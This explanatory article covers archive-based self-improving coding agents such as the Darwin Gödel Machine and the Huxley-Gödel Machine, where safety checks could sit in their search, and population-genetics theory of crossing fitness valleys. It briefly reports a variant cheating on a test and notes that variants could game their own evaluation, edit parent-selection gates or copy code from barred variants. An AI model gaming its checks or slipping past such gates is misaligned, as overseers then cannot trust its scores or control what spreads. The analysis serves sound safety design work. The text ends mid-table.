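# Safety checks on single changes, lineages and whole archives in self-improving AI

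## How does archive-based self-improvement work, and where can a safety check be placed?

A self-improving AI system is a program that changes part of itself to perform better, then uses the changed version to make the next change. Some recent systems store many of their own versions in an archive. Any version in the archive can become the starting point for further changes, even one that performs worse than the version it came from. A safety check can examine each change separately, the chain of changes behind a version, or the archive as a whole. The choice depends on how the system makes, tests and keeps its versions.

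Most working examples are coding agents, which combine a language model with a program that lets the model read files, run commands and edit code. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides such an agent into a foundation model (the large pretrained network) and a scaffold (the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around it). A system can improve either part. Updating the model is slower and gives more lasting gains, while changes to the scaffold are usually faster and easier to undo. The systems below leave the model frozen and rewrite the scaffold. Since the scaffold is ordinary code, an agent that edits code well can edit its own scaffold. These edits can still change the agent's behaviour, because the same network can do more, including more harm, once its scaffold gives it a new tool or more attempts at a task.

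### From proofs to benchmark tests

EURISKO, a system that Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s, modified its own problem-solving rules, but Ren and colleagues recount that it depended heavily on its user to judge the results and prune the bad ones. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposed removing the human judge. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

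The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. It also holds a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial code, what is known about its environment, and a utility function, typically the reward it can expect over the rest of its life:

u = E[r(now) + … + r(T)]

Here r is the reward at each time step, T is the end of the machine's life and E is the expected value. The searcher generates pairs of a replacement program and a proof. When a proof establishes that switching to the replacement now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone, the machine runs the replacement, which may overwrite anything, including the proof searcher. The utility of leaving the code alone includes whatever the unmodified program might still find later, so a small gain that would block a larger one fails the test. Schmidhuber therefore calls an accepted rewrite globally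 optimal, relative to the axioms and the available resources.

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, so even a machine with unlimited computing power has to pass over some good rewrites. A real computer has to pass over many more. The proof is also limited as a safety check because, by construction, it concerns only the utility function. A rewrite could have a valid proof and still cause harm that the function leaves out.

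*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) reformulates Schmidhuber's idea for coding agents as a rule that accepts or rejects a child, given its parent and the remaining budget. Such a rule is a gate, a check that decides whether a version may go further.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that nobody can prove in practice that a change to a language-model agent will help, because the effect depends on how the model was trained and on the task. A testing tool that works well in one setup may confuse the agent in another. Their system, the DGM, therefore doesn't require a proof. It makes the change first and then measures the result on coding benchmarks. A search that relies on measured gains can get stuck at a version that no single change improves, and they use the archive to avoid this.

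### One iteration of the Darwin Gödel Machine

Each complete version in the archive is called a variant. A variant's score measures how well it does the task that the search optimises, here as the fraction of benchmark problems it solves. A run begins with one deliberately simple variant that has two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and overwriting files.

The search first picks a parent at random, with weights. For a variant with score α and n working children, Zhang and colleagues set the weight to

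w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

and the chance of selection is that weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor rises steeply with the score around 50 per cent. The second halves the weight after one working child and cuts it to a third after two, which steers the search towards variants it has explored less. Only a variant with a perfect score drops out of the draw. Every other variant keeps some chance, however badly it does.

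A separate language model (OpenAI's o1 in the published runs) then diagnoses the parent. Its input includes the parent's code, the log of a task the parent failed, the patch the parent produced and the benchmark's private tests. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a software issue, like those posted on GitHub. Showing the model the private tests could let answers leak into the agent's code, but Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and modifications by hand and saw no sign of this.

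The parent carries out the request on its own code, and the edited copy is the child. In the main experiments, the parent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, to make the edits. One edit removed a command that overwrote whole files and added one that replaces a single piece of text. The new command fails if the text is missing or appears more than once. Many later variants descended from the version with that edit.

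Testing comes next, in stages, because 60 problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, cost about $350 to run. Every child gets 10 problems, mainly to establish that it can still edit code. If it can, it gets another 50. A child that solves more than 40 per cent of those 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive gets 140 more, for a total of 200. (On Polyglot, a cheaper benchmark in several programming languages, there are only two stages, and a child has to solve more than 40 per cent of its first 10 problems to reach the next 50.)

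The last step is storage. A child enters the archive if it compiles and can still edit a codebase. There is no minimum score, so a child that scores far below its parent is still kept. The search has already scored the child by this point, but only records the score for use in later draws. On SWE-bench, 51.3 per cent of the generated variants met the condition, so a run of 80 iterations added roughly 40 children to the archive and discarded about as many because they could no longer modify themselves.

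Zhang and colleagues want to keep such variants as stepping stones, because useful variants may descend from them. The best score on SWE-bench rose from 20 to 50 per cent over the run, but scores dipped twice along the lineage that led to the best variant.

Later systems keep the archive but change how modifications are proposed. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) stores children by the same rule as the DGM but lets each variant also rewrite the procedure that proposes changes, which was fixed by hand in the DGM. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Changzhi Liu and colleagues, 2026) bases each modification on evidence from several tasks and lines of descent, whereas the DGM used one agent's record on one task.

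### A tree of six variants

Because every child has one parent, the archive forms a tree. The small example below has invented scores, each out of 60 problems.

```
A  20%
├── B  30%
│   ├── D  25%
│   │   └── F  45%
│   └── E  35%
└── C  15%
```

A modification is the change that turns a parent into a child. Each line in the tree is one modification, so the six variants are linked by five. A lineage is the chain from the starting version to a given variant, so the lineage of F is A, B, D, F. A clade, a term Wang and colleagues borrowed from biology, is a variant together with all its descendants. The clade of B contains B, D, E and F. The population is everything in the archive at one time, which here is all six variants.

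The same variant can look different in each of these views. The change from B to D lowered the score by five percentage points, or three problems out of 60. In F's lineage, D is a fitness valley, a low point between a good variant and a better one. A search that branched only from its best variant would have continued from E and never produced F by this route.

The DGM's formula makes the route through D fairly likely. Suppose the archive holds A to E and F does not exist yet. The chances of becoming the next parent are about 53 per cent for E, 22 for D, 12 for B, 9 for C and 5 for A. D is almost twice as likely to be chosen as its parent B, although it scores lower, because B already has two working children and D has none. C, the weakest of the five, is also more likely to be chosen than A. *Hyperagents* changes the midpoint of the formula's curve from a fixed 50 per cent to the average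 of the three best scores. Weak variants therefore become less likely to be chosen as the best ones improve, but their chance never reaches zero.

### Where a gate can stand

A safety check can run before the search stores a variant, before the search uses it as a parent, or before anyone releases it outside the search.

A storage gate sits between the test and the archive. The DGM already has one, whose only condition is working code, so a safety test could be added there. This is the strictest position because a variant that fails leaves no descendants. If the gate had rejected D, for example, F could not have come from it. Developers who put a safety test here must accept that it will also remove some stepping stones.

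Placing the check at storage assumes that test results already exist, which is true of the DGM but not of every design. The Huxley-Gödel Machine treats making a child and testing it as separate actions. A new child joins the tree at once and is tested one problem at a time, whenever the search selects it for testing. To pick a parent, the search draws a random number for each variant from a distribution based on the results in its clade. Darzi, Balija and He (2026) show in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* that the draw for a variant with no results yet is uniform between 0 and 1, with a mean of one half. Under the published rule, an untested variant can therefore draw the highest number and become a parent. A storage gate in such a system would need its own safety test.

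Darzi and colleagues also show that a filter can act before any proposed edit runs. To save computation, their search generates eight edits, scores each from the parent's solve rate and a numerical summary of the edit, and builds and tests only the one with the highest score. A safety filter at the same point could keep dangerous code from ever running. However, the scores were only loosely related to measured performance, with rank correlations between 0.18 and 0.34, and without evidence I would not expect predictions of risk from an edit's text to be much more accurate.

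A parent gate lets the search store a variant but stops it from producing children. Developers can then study the variant, test it again with better tools, and lift the restriction if it turns out to be harmless. Checking at this point matters because a parent in these systems both passes on its code and writes the modification that produces the child, so a parent with a dangerous behavior could write that behavior into the next version.

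A variant barred from becoming a parent can still influence later variants. In *Hyperagents*, the part of a variant that proposes changes can access the whole archive, including earlier variants and their evaluations, so it could copy code from a barred variant into a child that does not descend from it. To prevent this, developers would also have to hide the barred variant's files from the rest of the search.

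A release gate applies when someone wants to take a variant out of the search and use it. It covers the fewest variants, often just one, so it can use the most thorough tests. It gives no protection during the search, and hundreds of pieces of model-written code may have run before the gate applies. If the chosen variant fails, its close relatives in the archive may share the fault.

The rules a gate enforces have to lie outside the code that variants can edit, wherever the gate is placed. The DGM does not let variants edit parent selection or the archive, and the main *Hyperagents* experiments also keep the evaluator and the task data fixed, partly to prevent variants from gaming their own evaluation. *Hyperagents* also reports preliminary experiments in which variants can modify parent selection. If a parent gate were part of that code, variants could change it too.

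### Absolute and relative checks

A gate also needs a standard for judging a variant's measured risk, which can be a fixed limit (an absolute check) or the measured risk of the variant's parent (a relative check). Suppose developers measure risk as the share of test runs in which a variant deletes files it should have left alone, and D does so in 2 per cent of runs and its child F in 3 per cent. An absolute check with a limit of 5 per cent passes F. A relative check rejects F if it allows no increase, but passes it if it allows an increase of one percentage point.

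An absolute check requires someone to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and then to measure risk on a scale that means the same thing for every variant. A relative check needs only the parent's result and some tolerance for noise, so it suits a system that creates variants by modifying existing ones. But whether a child passes then depends on its parent, so a child with a 10 per cent failure rate passes if its parent's rate was 11 per cent.

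The systems above already use both kinds of comparison to judge performance. The Gödel machine's proof is relative because it compares a rewrite with leaving the code unchanged. The DGM's condition for storage is absolute because it requires the child to be able to edit code, regardless of what its parent could do.

### The safeguards in the published experiments

Zhang and colleagues ran all DGM agents and self-modifications in sandboxes, which limit what a program can do to the host computer, and set a strict time limit for each execution. Variants could change only their own Python code, and the search pursued only coding benchmarks. The team monitored performance and code changes, recorded every modification so that they could trace a fault or return to an earlier version, and did not deploy the resulting agents in real development work. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana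 AI, which helped develop the system, also lists human supervision and strict limits on web access. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* code repository warns that it executes untrusted, model-generated code, which may behave destructively even though overt malice is highly unlikely.

None of these measures was a safety score that a variant had to pass. The sandbox and time limits restricted what a variant could do while it ran, but did not affect whether it stayed in the archive or had children. The record of changes let the team catch a variant that had cheated on a test, but only when people went back and read the record. According to the paper, the system evaluated its proposed modifications without human intervention.

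The *Hyperagents* experiments followed the same pattern, with containers that had no general access to outside networks, limits on computing resources, final test tasks hidden from the agents, and public logs of prompts, code changes and failures. Variants that compiled again entered the archive without a safety test. In the DGM paper, Zhang and colleagues had suggested that researchers might explore an unmodifiable part of the system that could evaluate and halt the rest, but they did not build one.

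## Do these searches really pass through worse versions, and does it pay?

Measured scores do fall on the way to good variants, but the published tests are too small to show that the variants themselves got worse. Searches with archives had better results in several experiments, although their advantage shrinks when the comparison search always builds on its best variant. The size of that advantage matters for safety because it determines how much a storage gate reduces performance when it removes stepping stones.

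### The two dips in the DGM's best lineage

Zhang and colleagues report an 80-iteration DGM run that raised the best SWE-bench score from 20 to 50 per cent. In the best variant's lineage, two children scored below their parents, at iterations 4 and 56. Both stayed in the archive, and each led to a later variant that outscored all its predecessors.

A score is only an estimate, since a language model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. For a variant that solves 40 per cent of problems in the long run, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) on 60 problems is

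√(0.4 × 0.6 / 60) = 0.063

or about six percentage points. The difference between two such variants, tested on separate sets of problems, would have a standard error of about nine points. Parent and child usually attempt the same problems, which removes some of the noise, and what counts then is how many problems change from solved to unsolved or back.

Suppose a child fails six problems that its parent solved and solves three that its parent failed, so its score falls by five points. If the two variants were equally good, a split at least this bad would still happen about a quarter of the time. If their results differed on ten problems, the child would have to fail nine of them and solve one, a fall of 13 points, for that probability to drop to about 1 per cent.

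Long lineages are also likely to contain a dip somewhere. Suppose a chain of ten modifications rises from 20 to 50 per cent, with each modification really adding three points. If ten problems changed result at each step, a child would score below its parent in about 18 per cent of steps, producing roughly two dips even though no variant was worse than its parent. These calculations are not in the DGM paper, and the real lineage may have had more or fewer steps, but they show that two dips would be unsurprising in a search without any real fitness valleys.

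In the staged tests, the first 60 problems all come from two software projects, Django and Sphinx, while the 140 extra problems for the strongest variants also cover others, such as Astropy. When a parent was tested on all 200 problems and its child on only 60, part of the difference in their scores may come from the mix of problems.

Running the two children and their parents again on all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, the version of the benchmark that the DGM used, could settle whether the children were really worse or just unlucky. The standard error of each score would then be about two points. Either way, a rule that rejected every child with a lower score than its parent would have discarded both variants. An archive can therefore help by keeping unlucky variants, as well as by keeping worse ones that lead to better ones.

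### The archive against hill climbing

Zhang and colleagues compared the DGM with three altered versions of the search. The starting variant scored 20.0 per cent on SWE-bench and 14.0 per cent on the Polyglot subset.

| Search | How it makes the next child | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM | A parent from anywhere in the archive edits itself | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive | The latest working variant edits itself | 23.0% | 14.0% |
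| No self-improvement | The starting variant edits a parent from the archive | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Greedy | The best variant so far edits itself | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The run without an archive did worst. It accepted any child that could still edit code, whatever its score, and discarded the parent, so a bad modification became the starting point for everything that followed. Only 32.5 per cent of the children it generated could still edit code, against 51.3 per cent for the DGM. This differs from hill climbing, the simplest elitist search, meaning one that never replaces its best variant with a worse one. A hill climber goes back to the parent and tries again if a child is worse. The no-archive run passed freely through worse versions and gained three points on one benchmark and nothing on the other, so tolerating low scores is not enough by itself for a search to do well.

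The greedy run is the fairer comparison. It follows the same rule as SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent that Maxime Robeyns and colleagues published in 2025. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), which surveys 31 works, describes SICA as the first coding agent to edit its own full codebase. Against the greedy run, the DGM's lead on SWE-bench falls from 27 points to about 10. Its lead on Polyglot is eight points, or four problems out of 50.

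The ten-point lead is suggestive but weak evidence of a real difference, because it is between one and a half and two standard errors. The standard error of the difference would be about five points if both final variants had attempted 200 problems, and about seven if the greedy one had attempted only 60. (Neither 60 nor 200 problems can give exactly 39.7 per cent, so it is unclear how many problems that score is based on.) These estimates count only the noise in testing, and another run of the same search could also make different modifications.

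Repeated runs give somewhat better evidence. Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM three times on Polyglot and found a mean best score of 40.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. With 50 problems, those figures are consistent with scores of 38, 42 and 42 per cent, all well above the greedy run's 30. But Zhang and colleagues report only one greedy result and no repeat runs on SWE-bench, where the dips occurred.

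The DGM run on SWE-bench also cost more, about $22,000 by the team's estimate, compared with about $10,000 each for the runs without an archive or without self-improvement. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that a fair comparison needs a common budget and that an archive's size alone does not show how much it contributes. With the same money, either of the cheaper searches could have run for about twice as long. That might not have closed the gap, since gains in the run without self-improvement tapered off early.

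Picking the best of many variants also inflates its score, because the top score tends to be partly luck. The DGM's best Polyglot variant scored 38.0 per cent on the 50 problems used in the search but 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The starting variant scored almost the same on both, at 14.0 and 14.2 per cent. The gain therefore shrank by about a third, from 24 points to 16.5, which is still substantial.

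The later *Hyperagents* experiments used more repeats. Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times and reported medians with 95 per cent confidence intervals. On predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, the full system reached 0.710 (0.590 to 0.750), while the version without an archive stayed at 0.0 (0.0 to 0.560). On designing reward functions for a simulated robot, the full system scored 0.372 and the version without an archive scored 0.116. Both differences were statistically significant.

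Here too, though, the version without an archive made every new variant the next parent, even if it had got worse, and none of the main experiments included a hill climber. The paper-review score also exaggerates the contrast, because the starting variant scored zero only because it gave its answers in the wrong format. A chain that never fixed the format stayed at zero, however well the underlying model could judge papers. On Polyglot, the full system reached a median of 34 per cent on the search problems, comparable to the original DGM.

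### When a score is a poor guide to descendants

The DGM and SICA both prefer parents with high scores. Wang and colleagues argue that this can mislead a search, because a high-scoring variant may have poor descendants while a weaker one starts a lineage that improves much more. They call this the metaproductivity-performance mismatch, and it is why their Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) evaluates clades.

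Their measure is clade metaproductivity, or CMP. For a variant a, it is the expected score of the best variant that a's clade will contain when the search ends:

CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)]

Here a′ ranges over every member of the clade in the final tree, and U is a variant's true success rate over all tasks. The expected value averages over the ways the search could continue, so a variant's CMP can change with the search rule. Wang and colleagues prove that exact CMP values would be enough to reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions to accept or reject a child. The proof assumes that tests are repeatable, that only the final agent's performance matters, and that each modification uses one unit of a known budget while proofs use none.

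Nobody can know these values during a search, so HGM estimates them from the tests already done:

estimated CMP = problems solved by the clade / problems attempted by the clade

Take a clade of three, with invented results, in which P is the parent of Q and Q is the parent of R.

| Variant | Solved / attempted | Own score | Clade total | Estimated CMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 / 20 | 40% | 29 / 60 | 48.3% |
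| Q | 3 / 10 | 30% | 21 / 40 | 52.5% |
| R | 18 / 30 | 60% | 18 / 30 | 60.0% |

Q, the fitness valley between P and R, has the lowest score of the three, but its estimated CMP is higher than P's because R's results count towards Q's estimate. R's 30 results carry three times the weight of Q's ten. HGM gives more tests to variants that do well, which pulls the estimate towards the scores of a clade's best members. The estimate is still an average, whereas CMP concerns the maximum.

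Before R existed, the estimates would have been 36.7 per cent for P and 30 per cent for Q. HGM's random draws vary more when a clade has few results, so early in a run Q would still beat P in roughly four draws out of ten. Q therefore gets its first chance because its estimate is uncertain, and that estimate rises only after a good descendant has appeared.

To measure the mismatch, Wang and colleagues compared each variant's predicted potential with the best score among its descendants in the finished search trees. For SICA and the DGM, the prediction was the variant's own score. For HGM, it was the clade estimate. Because a clade's results include those of the best descendant, they removed the whole branch containing that descendant from the estimate, along with the variant's own results.

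The table gives the results of the searches and the correlations, which are weighted by the number of tests behind each prediction. In each pair of figures, the first is for SWE-bench and the second is for Polyglot.

| Search | Correlation with best descendant | Final score | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.44 / 0.27 | 50.0% / 25.4% | did not finish / 572 |
| DGM | 0.29 / 0.38 | 53.3% / 27.1% | 1,231 / 2,385 |
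| HGM | 0.78 / 0.63 | 56.7% / 30.5% | 517 / 347 |

Without the weights, HGM's correlations are 0.51 and 0.87, still higher than the others. All the correlations are positive, so a variant's own score gives some information about its descendants, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

Part of the mismatch comes from how the target is defined. Every other variant descends from the starting variant, so the starting variant always gets the highest value, although it is usually one of the weakest. Other early variants have also had more time to produce good descendants. Both effects would lower the correlation even if better parents always had better children. Noisy tests lower it too. If half the variation in scores were noise, a true correlation of 0.6 would be measured as about 0.4. The low figures for SICA and the DGM are therefore a reason to doubt that scores are a good guide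 to choosing parents, but they don't show that a search gains by choosing weak ones.

The final scores are closer together than the correlations. All three searches started at 40.0 per cent on SWE-bench and 20.3 per cent on Polyglot, with a limit of 800 tests, each of one variant on one problem. On SWE-bench, SICA's best variant solved 30 of the 60 problems, the DGM's 32 and HGM's 34. The Polyglot percentages are consistent with 15, 16 and 18 problems out of 59. Wang and colleagues give one score per method and no spread across runs, so differences of one or two problems are weak evidence of which search is better.

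SICA's SWE-bench result is the most informative about hill climbing. The run got stuck after 360 tests because its prompts repeatedly exceeded the language model's length limit. With less than half the budget, it finished only two problems behind the DGM. On Polyglot it finished one problem behind, using about a quarter of the CPU-hours. The DGM paper's ten-point lead over greedy search therefore shrank to about three points when another team compared the two approaches with newer models.

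HGM's saving in time is much larger than its lead in score, but only part of the saving can come from CMP, because HGM also runs tests and modifications in parallel and can stop testing an unpromising variant after a few problems. In a longer run of 8,000 tests on all 500 problems, HGM raised the score from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. On problems from another benchmark that the search had never used, the score rose from 34.8 to 40.1 per cent. These results are better evidence that the improvement is real, although Wang and colleagues did not run a hill climber at that scale.

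### Successors in 2026

*Mendel Gödel Machine* uses the archive as a source of evidence as well as parents, for example by showing a failing variant how a variant from another lineage handled the same problem. With 200 tests and 24 modifications for each method, its search scored 78.3 per cent on the 60 SWE-bench problems and 93.2 per cent on Polyglot, while HGM scored 73.3 and 77.9 per cent. When Liu and colleagues removed the comparisons between lineages, the Polyglot score fell to 74.6 per cent.

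The new method's gains also carried over better to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. Its variant scored 26.7 per cent, while the variant that HGM evolved on Polyglot scored 13.3, below the starting variant's 16.7. The researchers acknowledge that they ran few repeats, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Still, the result suggests that an archive can help even when the search doesn't have to pass through worse versions. Their simulations support this too. In the simulated model, every correct change helps, so the search never needs to get worse first. The new method still beat both HGM and the DGM whenever the comparisons made its edits more accurate.

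Other successors try to reduce testing. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) has a language model compare variants in pairs and uses the resulting ranking to guide the choice of parents. This could reduce the archive's diversity. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* warns that a judge that keeps favouring familiar edits can suppress the unusual branches the archive is meant to preserve.

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) reports steady progress along a single chain. Its system, ELITE, makes several children of one parent and merges their changes into the next version. Over six accepted versions, the score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 71.7 to 83.3 per cent, with 73.3 after the first and 80.0 after the third. A variant that instead used benchmark results to pick one child scored higher on that benchmark, with 91.7 per cent against a three-run mean of 85.6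 for ELITE, but about three and seven points lower on two others. The variant was run only once, but the result fits the DGM's Polyglot results, where part of the gain was specific to the problems used for selection.

How much self-improvement itself helps also varies. In the DGM experiment, having the starting variant write every edit lowered the SWE-bench score by 11 points. In *SelfSearch* (2026), a similar restriction lowered the score by only 1.7 points with a GPT model and 2.9 with a DeepSeek model. One possible reason is that newer models can already edit agent code well with a simple scaffold, which leaves less for later variants to improve.

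### Where simple hill climbing is enough

Some of the strongest results for hill climbing come from program searches in which the system that writes the edits stays fixed. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, kept no archive, only the best program found so far. In each round a language model wrote up to 512 edits of that program, and the best edit replaced it if it scored at least as well. This method beat the published results of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary program search, on two of three mathematical problems. One of the two was packing 26 circles into a square, which took 14 rounds. The method fell short on the third problem, which concerned sums and differences of sets. Beck and colleagues also tried several ways of adding diversity and found them unnecessary.

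The DGM generated 80 children in a whole run, less than a sixth of the number of edits in one of those rounds. A search that can try hundreds of edits from the same point is more likely to find a direct improvement and has less need to go through a worse version. Scores in that larger search were also cheap to compute, while testing on 60 SWE-bench problems cost hundreds of dollars and gave a noisy result.

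*Greedy Is a Strong Default* (Li, 2026) compared hill climbing with simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate but does so less often as the search goes on. A language model proposed the changes in four machine-learning tasks. Across the tasks, accepting worse candidates gave no benefit. On writing rules to classify breast tumours, hill climbing averaged 95.9 per cent accuracy over three runs and annealing 94.1 per cent, a difference of about two of the 114 test cases. Hill climbing also needed half as many rounds.

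Li's explanation is that a language model proposes changes from a narrow range of sensible options. If that range contains only one peak, the search can reach it through improvements alone, and accepting a worse candidate wastes a step. Annealing could still help if the range contains several peaks or the model knows less about the task. The tasks involved tuning settings and short rule lists, so the argument may not extend to agents that rewrite their own tools, where one change can affect what the next can do.

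Noise can also hide any advantage a more elaborate search has. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) studied searches for agent scaffolds that solve competition mathematics problems. It compared ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary search, with random sampling, which asks a model for many separate programs and keeps the best. Each search chose its scaffold using three evaluations. When the team repeated the evaluations ten times, the chosen scaffolds scored lower than before, and the two methods were indistinguishable. Both did worse than a hand-written scaffold that asked the model several times and took the most common answer.

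## How does a search cross a fitness valley, and what does an archive change?

Natural selection, like a search that always builds on its best variant, favours whatever is fitter now, so it has difficulty producing useful traits that need several mutations and bring no benefit until all are present. Population geneticists have calculated how long a population takes to acquire such a trait, and computer scientists have proved related results about simple search algorithms. These results help explain why hill climbing works on some problems and gets stuck on others. But they assume that a search can lose variants, and the DGM never removes a working variant from its archive. This changes the calculation and affects how long a safety approval lasts.

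### Mutations that help only together

Epistasis means that the effect of a mutation depends on which other mutations are present. In sign epistasis, mutations that are harmful or neutral on their own become useful in combination. Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009), in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, give the example of a signalling pathway, where a new function may need changes to both a receptor and the molecule that binds to it. ("Harmful" here means that a mutation lowers fitness, not that it is unsafe.)

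A coding agent could have the same problem. Suppose one edit makes a search tool return its results in a new format, and another lets the agent read that format. Either edit alone breaks the tool, but together they improve it, so a variant with only one of them is in a fitness valley. Edits can also be safe separately but dangerous together.

Weissman and colleagues model a population of N individuals, each with one parent, as in the DGM's tree. The original type has fitness 1, the type with one mutation has fitness 1 − δ, and the type with both mutations has fitness 1 + s. The first mutation occurs at rate μ₀ per individual per generation and the second at rate μ₁.

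A population can cross a fitness valley in two ways. In sequential fixation, the first mutation spreads by luck until every individual has it (it is then "fixed"), and the second arises later. This works mainly in small populations. In a population of N, a new neutral mutation has a 1 in N chance of becoming fixed, and a harmful one has a much smaller chance unless the population is tiny.

The other way is stochastic tunnelling, in which the second mutation arises in the small group that carries the first, before that group has spread. The group would normally have died out, but the member with both mutations has an advantage, and its descendants take over without most of the population ever passing through the valley.

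### How fast a population tunnels

The crossing rate depends on how large the group with the first mutation can grow. If the mutation is neutral, the group lasts for T generations with probability about 1/T, and by then it has about T members. It has therefore had roughly T² chances to produce the second mutation. Each chance succeeds with probability of about μ₁s, because the mutation has to occur (probability μ₁) and the new type then has to avoid dying out by chance while it is still rare (probability about s). A group becomes likely to succeed once T² reaches 1/(μ₁s), and the probability of lasting that long is about √(μ₁s).

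A harmful mutation limits the group to about 1/δ members. It then gets only about 1/δ² chances, and even that happens with probability of about δ, so the overall probability of success is μ₁s/δ. New groups appear Nμ₀ times per generation, which gives the expected number of generations before the population crosses:

near-neutral intermediate, δ far below 2√(μ₁s): 1 / (Nμ₀√(μ₁s))

harmful intermediate, δ far above 2√(μ₁s): δ / (Nμ₀μ₁s)

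Both formulas require a population large enough for tunnelling to be more likely than fixation. For a near-neutral intermediate, the threshold is 1/√(μ₁s). For a harmful one it is

(1/δ) × ln(1 + δ(e^δ − 1)/(μ₁s))

The near-neutral formula also requires Nμ₀ to be well below 1, so that groups with the first mutation are too rare to compete with each other. The formula for a harmful first mutation still holds above that limit, up to extremely large populations.

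In a population of 100,000, suppose both mutations occur at a rate of 0.00001 and together give a fitness advantage of 0.1. The first mutation then counts as harmful, rather than near-neutral, if it lowers fitness by more than 0.002.

| | Intermediate costs nothing | Intermediate costs 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one new intermediate leads to success | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Expected time to cross | about 1,000 generations | about 50,000 generations |
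| Size the successful group reaches | about 1,000 | about 20 |
| Smallest population in which tunnelling dominates | 1,000 | about 160 |

The 1,000-generation figure is rough because Nμ₀ is exactly 1 here. The formula for larger populations gives about 1,250, and adding the successful group's drifting time gives about 1,700. Weissman and colleagues checked their theory against simulations, with 500 runs for each setting. The two agreed closely except at this border, where the predictions were accurate only to within about 30 per cent.

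Even the slower crossing is much faster than waiting for both mutations to occur at once in the same individual, which would take about a million generations. When the first mutation is harmful, only about 20 individuals in 100,000 carry it shortly before the successful type appears, so a snapshot of the population would show almost no sign of it.

The difference between neutral and harmful intermediates is much larger in wider valleys. Suppose the trait needs three mutations, with all rates as before. If both intermediates are neutral, the chance that a new single mutant succeeds falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. If each reduces fitness by 0.05, the chance falls from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 250 million, because each extra step multiplies it by μ/δ.

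Some evidence suggests that real genes cross deep valleys by tunnelling. In *How Often Do Protein Genes Navigate Valleys of Low Fitness?*, Nelson and Grishin (2019) cite an earlier estimate that RNA molecules in mammals crossed valleys at least ten times deeper than sequential fixation would allow. Their own simulations of proteins with at most 16 amino acids also produced deep crossings on the time scale of human evolution. But in the deepest crossings, a later mutation mostly repaired the damage by restoring a similar amino acid at the same place, so a lineage can cross a deep valley and end up close to where it started.

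### Why mid-sized populations are the greediest

Populations can often improve without crossing a valley. In *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*, Ochs and Desai (2015) studied populations that could gain fitness in two ways, either through one mutation that helps immediately or through a pair that leads through a valley to a larger gain. A population that takes the first path can no longer take the second. They found that mid-sized populations were the most likely to take the immediate gain.

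Small populations cross more often because chance strongly influences which mutations spread. Suppose the immediate gain in fitness is 0.02, the valley is a loss of 0.01, the far side is a gain of 0.1 and every mutation rate is 0.00001. Ochs and Desai's formulas then give a population of 10 a 34 per cent chance of taking the valley route. With 100 individuals, selection removes the intermediate more reliably and the chance falls to about 7 per cent. With 1,000, fixation of the intermediate is practically impossible and tunnelling is still rare, so the chance is about half a per cent.

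The chance of crossing a valley rises again in much larger populations. An immediately useful mutation takes hundreds of generations to spread, and a large population keeps producing intermediates until then. One of these may acquire its second mutation in time to overtake the immediately useful one. A hill climber is most like the mid-sized population, since it reliably rejects anything worse and seldom makes enough attempts to find two changes at once.

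### Jumping across or walking through

Computer scientists usually study search on strings of zeros and ones, where a change flips one or more bits. *How to Escape Local Optima in Black Box Optimisation* (Oliveto, Paixão and colleagues, 2017) compares three algorithms on a valley with adjustable length and depth. Length is the number of steps along the path from one peak to the other, and depth is the drop in fitness from the first peak to the bottom.

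All three algorithms keep a single current solution, but they differ in how they change it and what they accept:

- The (1+1) EA, a basic evolutionary algorithm, flips each of the n bits with probability 1/n and keeps the result only if it is at least as good. It is elitist, so it has to jump over every worse point in one go.
- The Metropolis algorithm flips one bit at a time. It always accepts an improvement, and accepts a loss of size x with probability e^(−αx). A small α, which corresponds to a high "temperature", makes it more tolerant.
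- SSWM, short for strong selection weak mutation, also flips one bit at a time. It accepts a change of size Δ with probability (1 − e^(−2βΔ)) / (1 − e^(−2NβΔ)), where β is the strength of selection and N the population size. This is the geneticists' formula for the chance that a new mutation becomes fixed, so SSWM is sequential fixation written as an algorithm.

The valley goes down for ℓ₁ steps from a peak of height d₁, then up for ℓ₂ steps to a higher peak of height d₂. The (1+1) EA only has to jump to the first point at least as high as the start, so the valley's effective length is L = ℓ₁ + d₁ℓ₂/d₂, with the last term rounded up. Oliveto and colleagues proved the following bounds on the expected number of evaluations.

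| Algorithm | Evaluations to reach the higher peak, up to constant factors |
|---|---|
| (1+1) EA | n^L |
| SSWM | between n × e^(2(N−1)βd₁(ℓ₁−1)/ℓ₁) and n × e^(2Nβd₁(ℓ₁+1)/ℓ₁), plus n × ℓ₂ |
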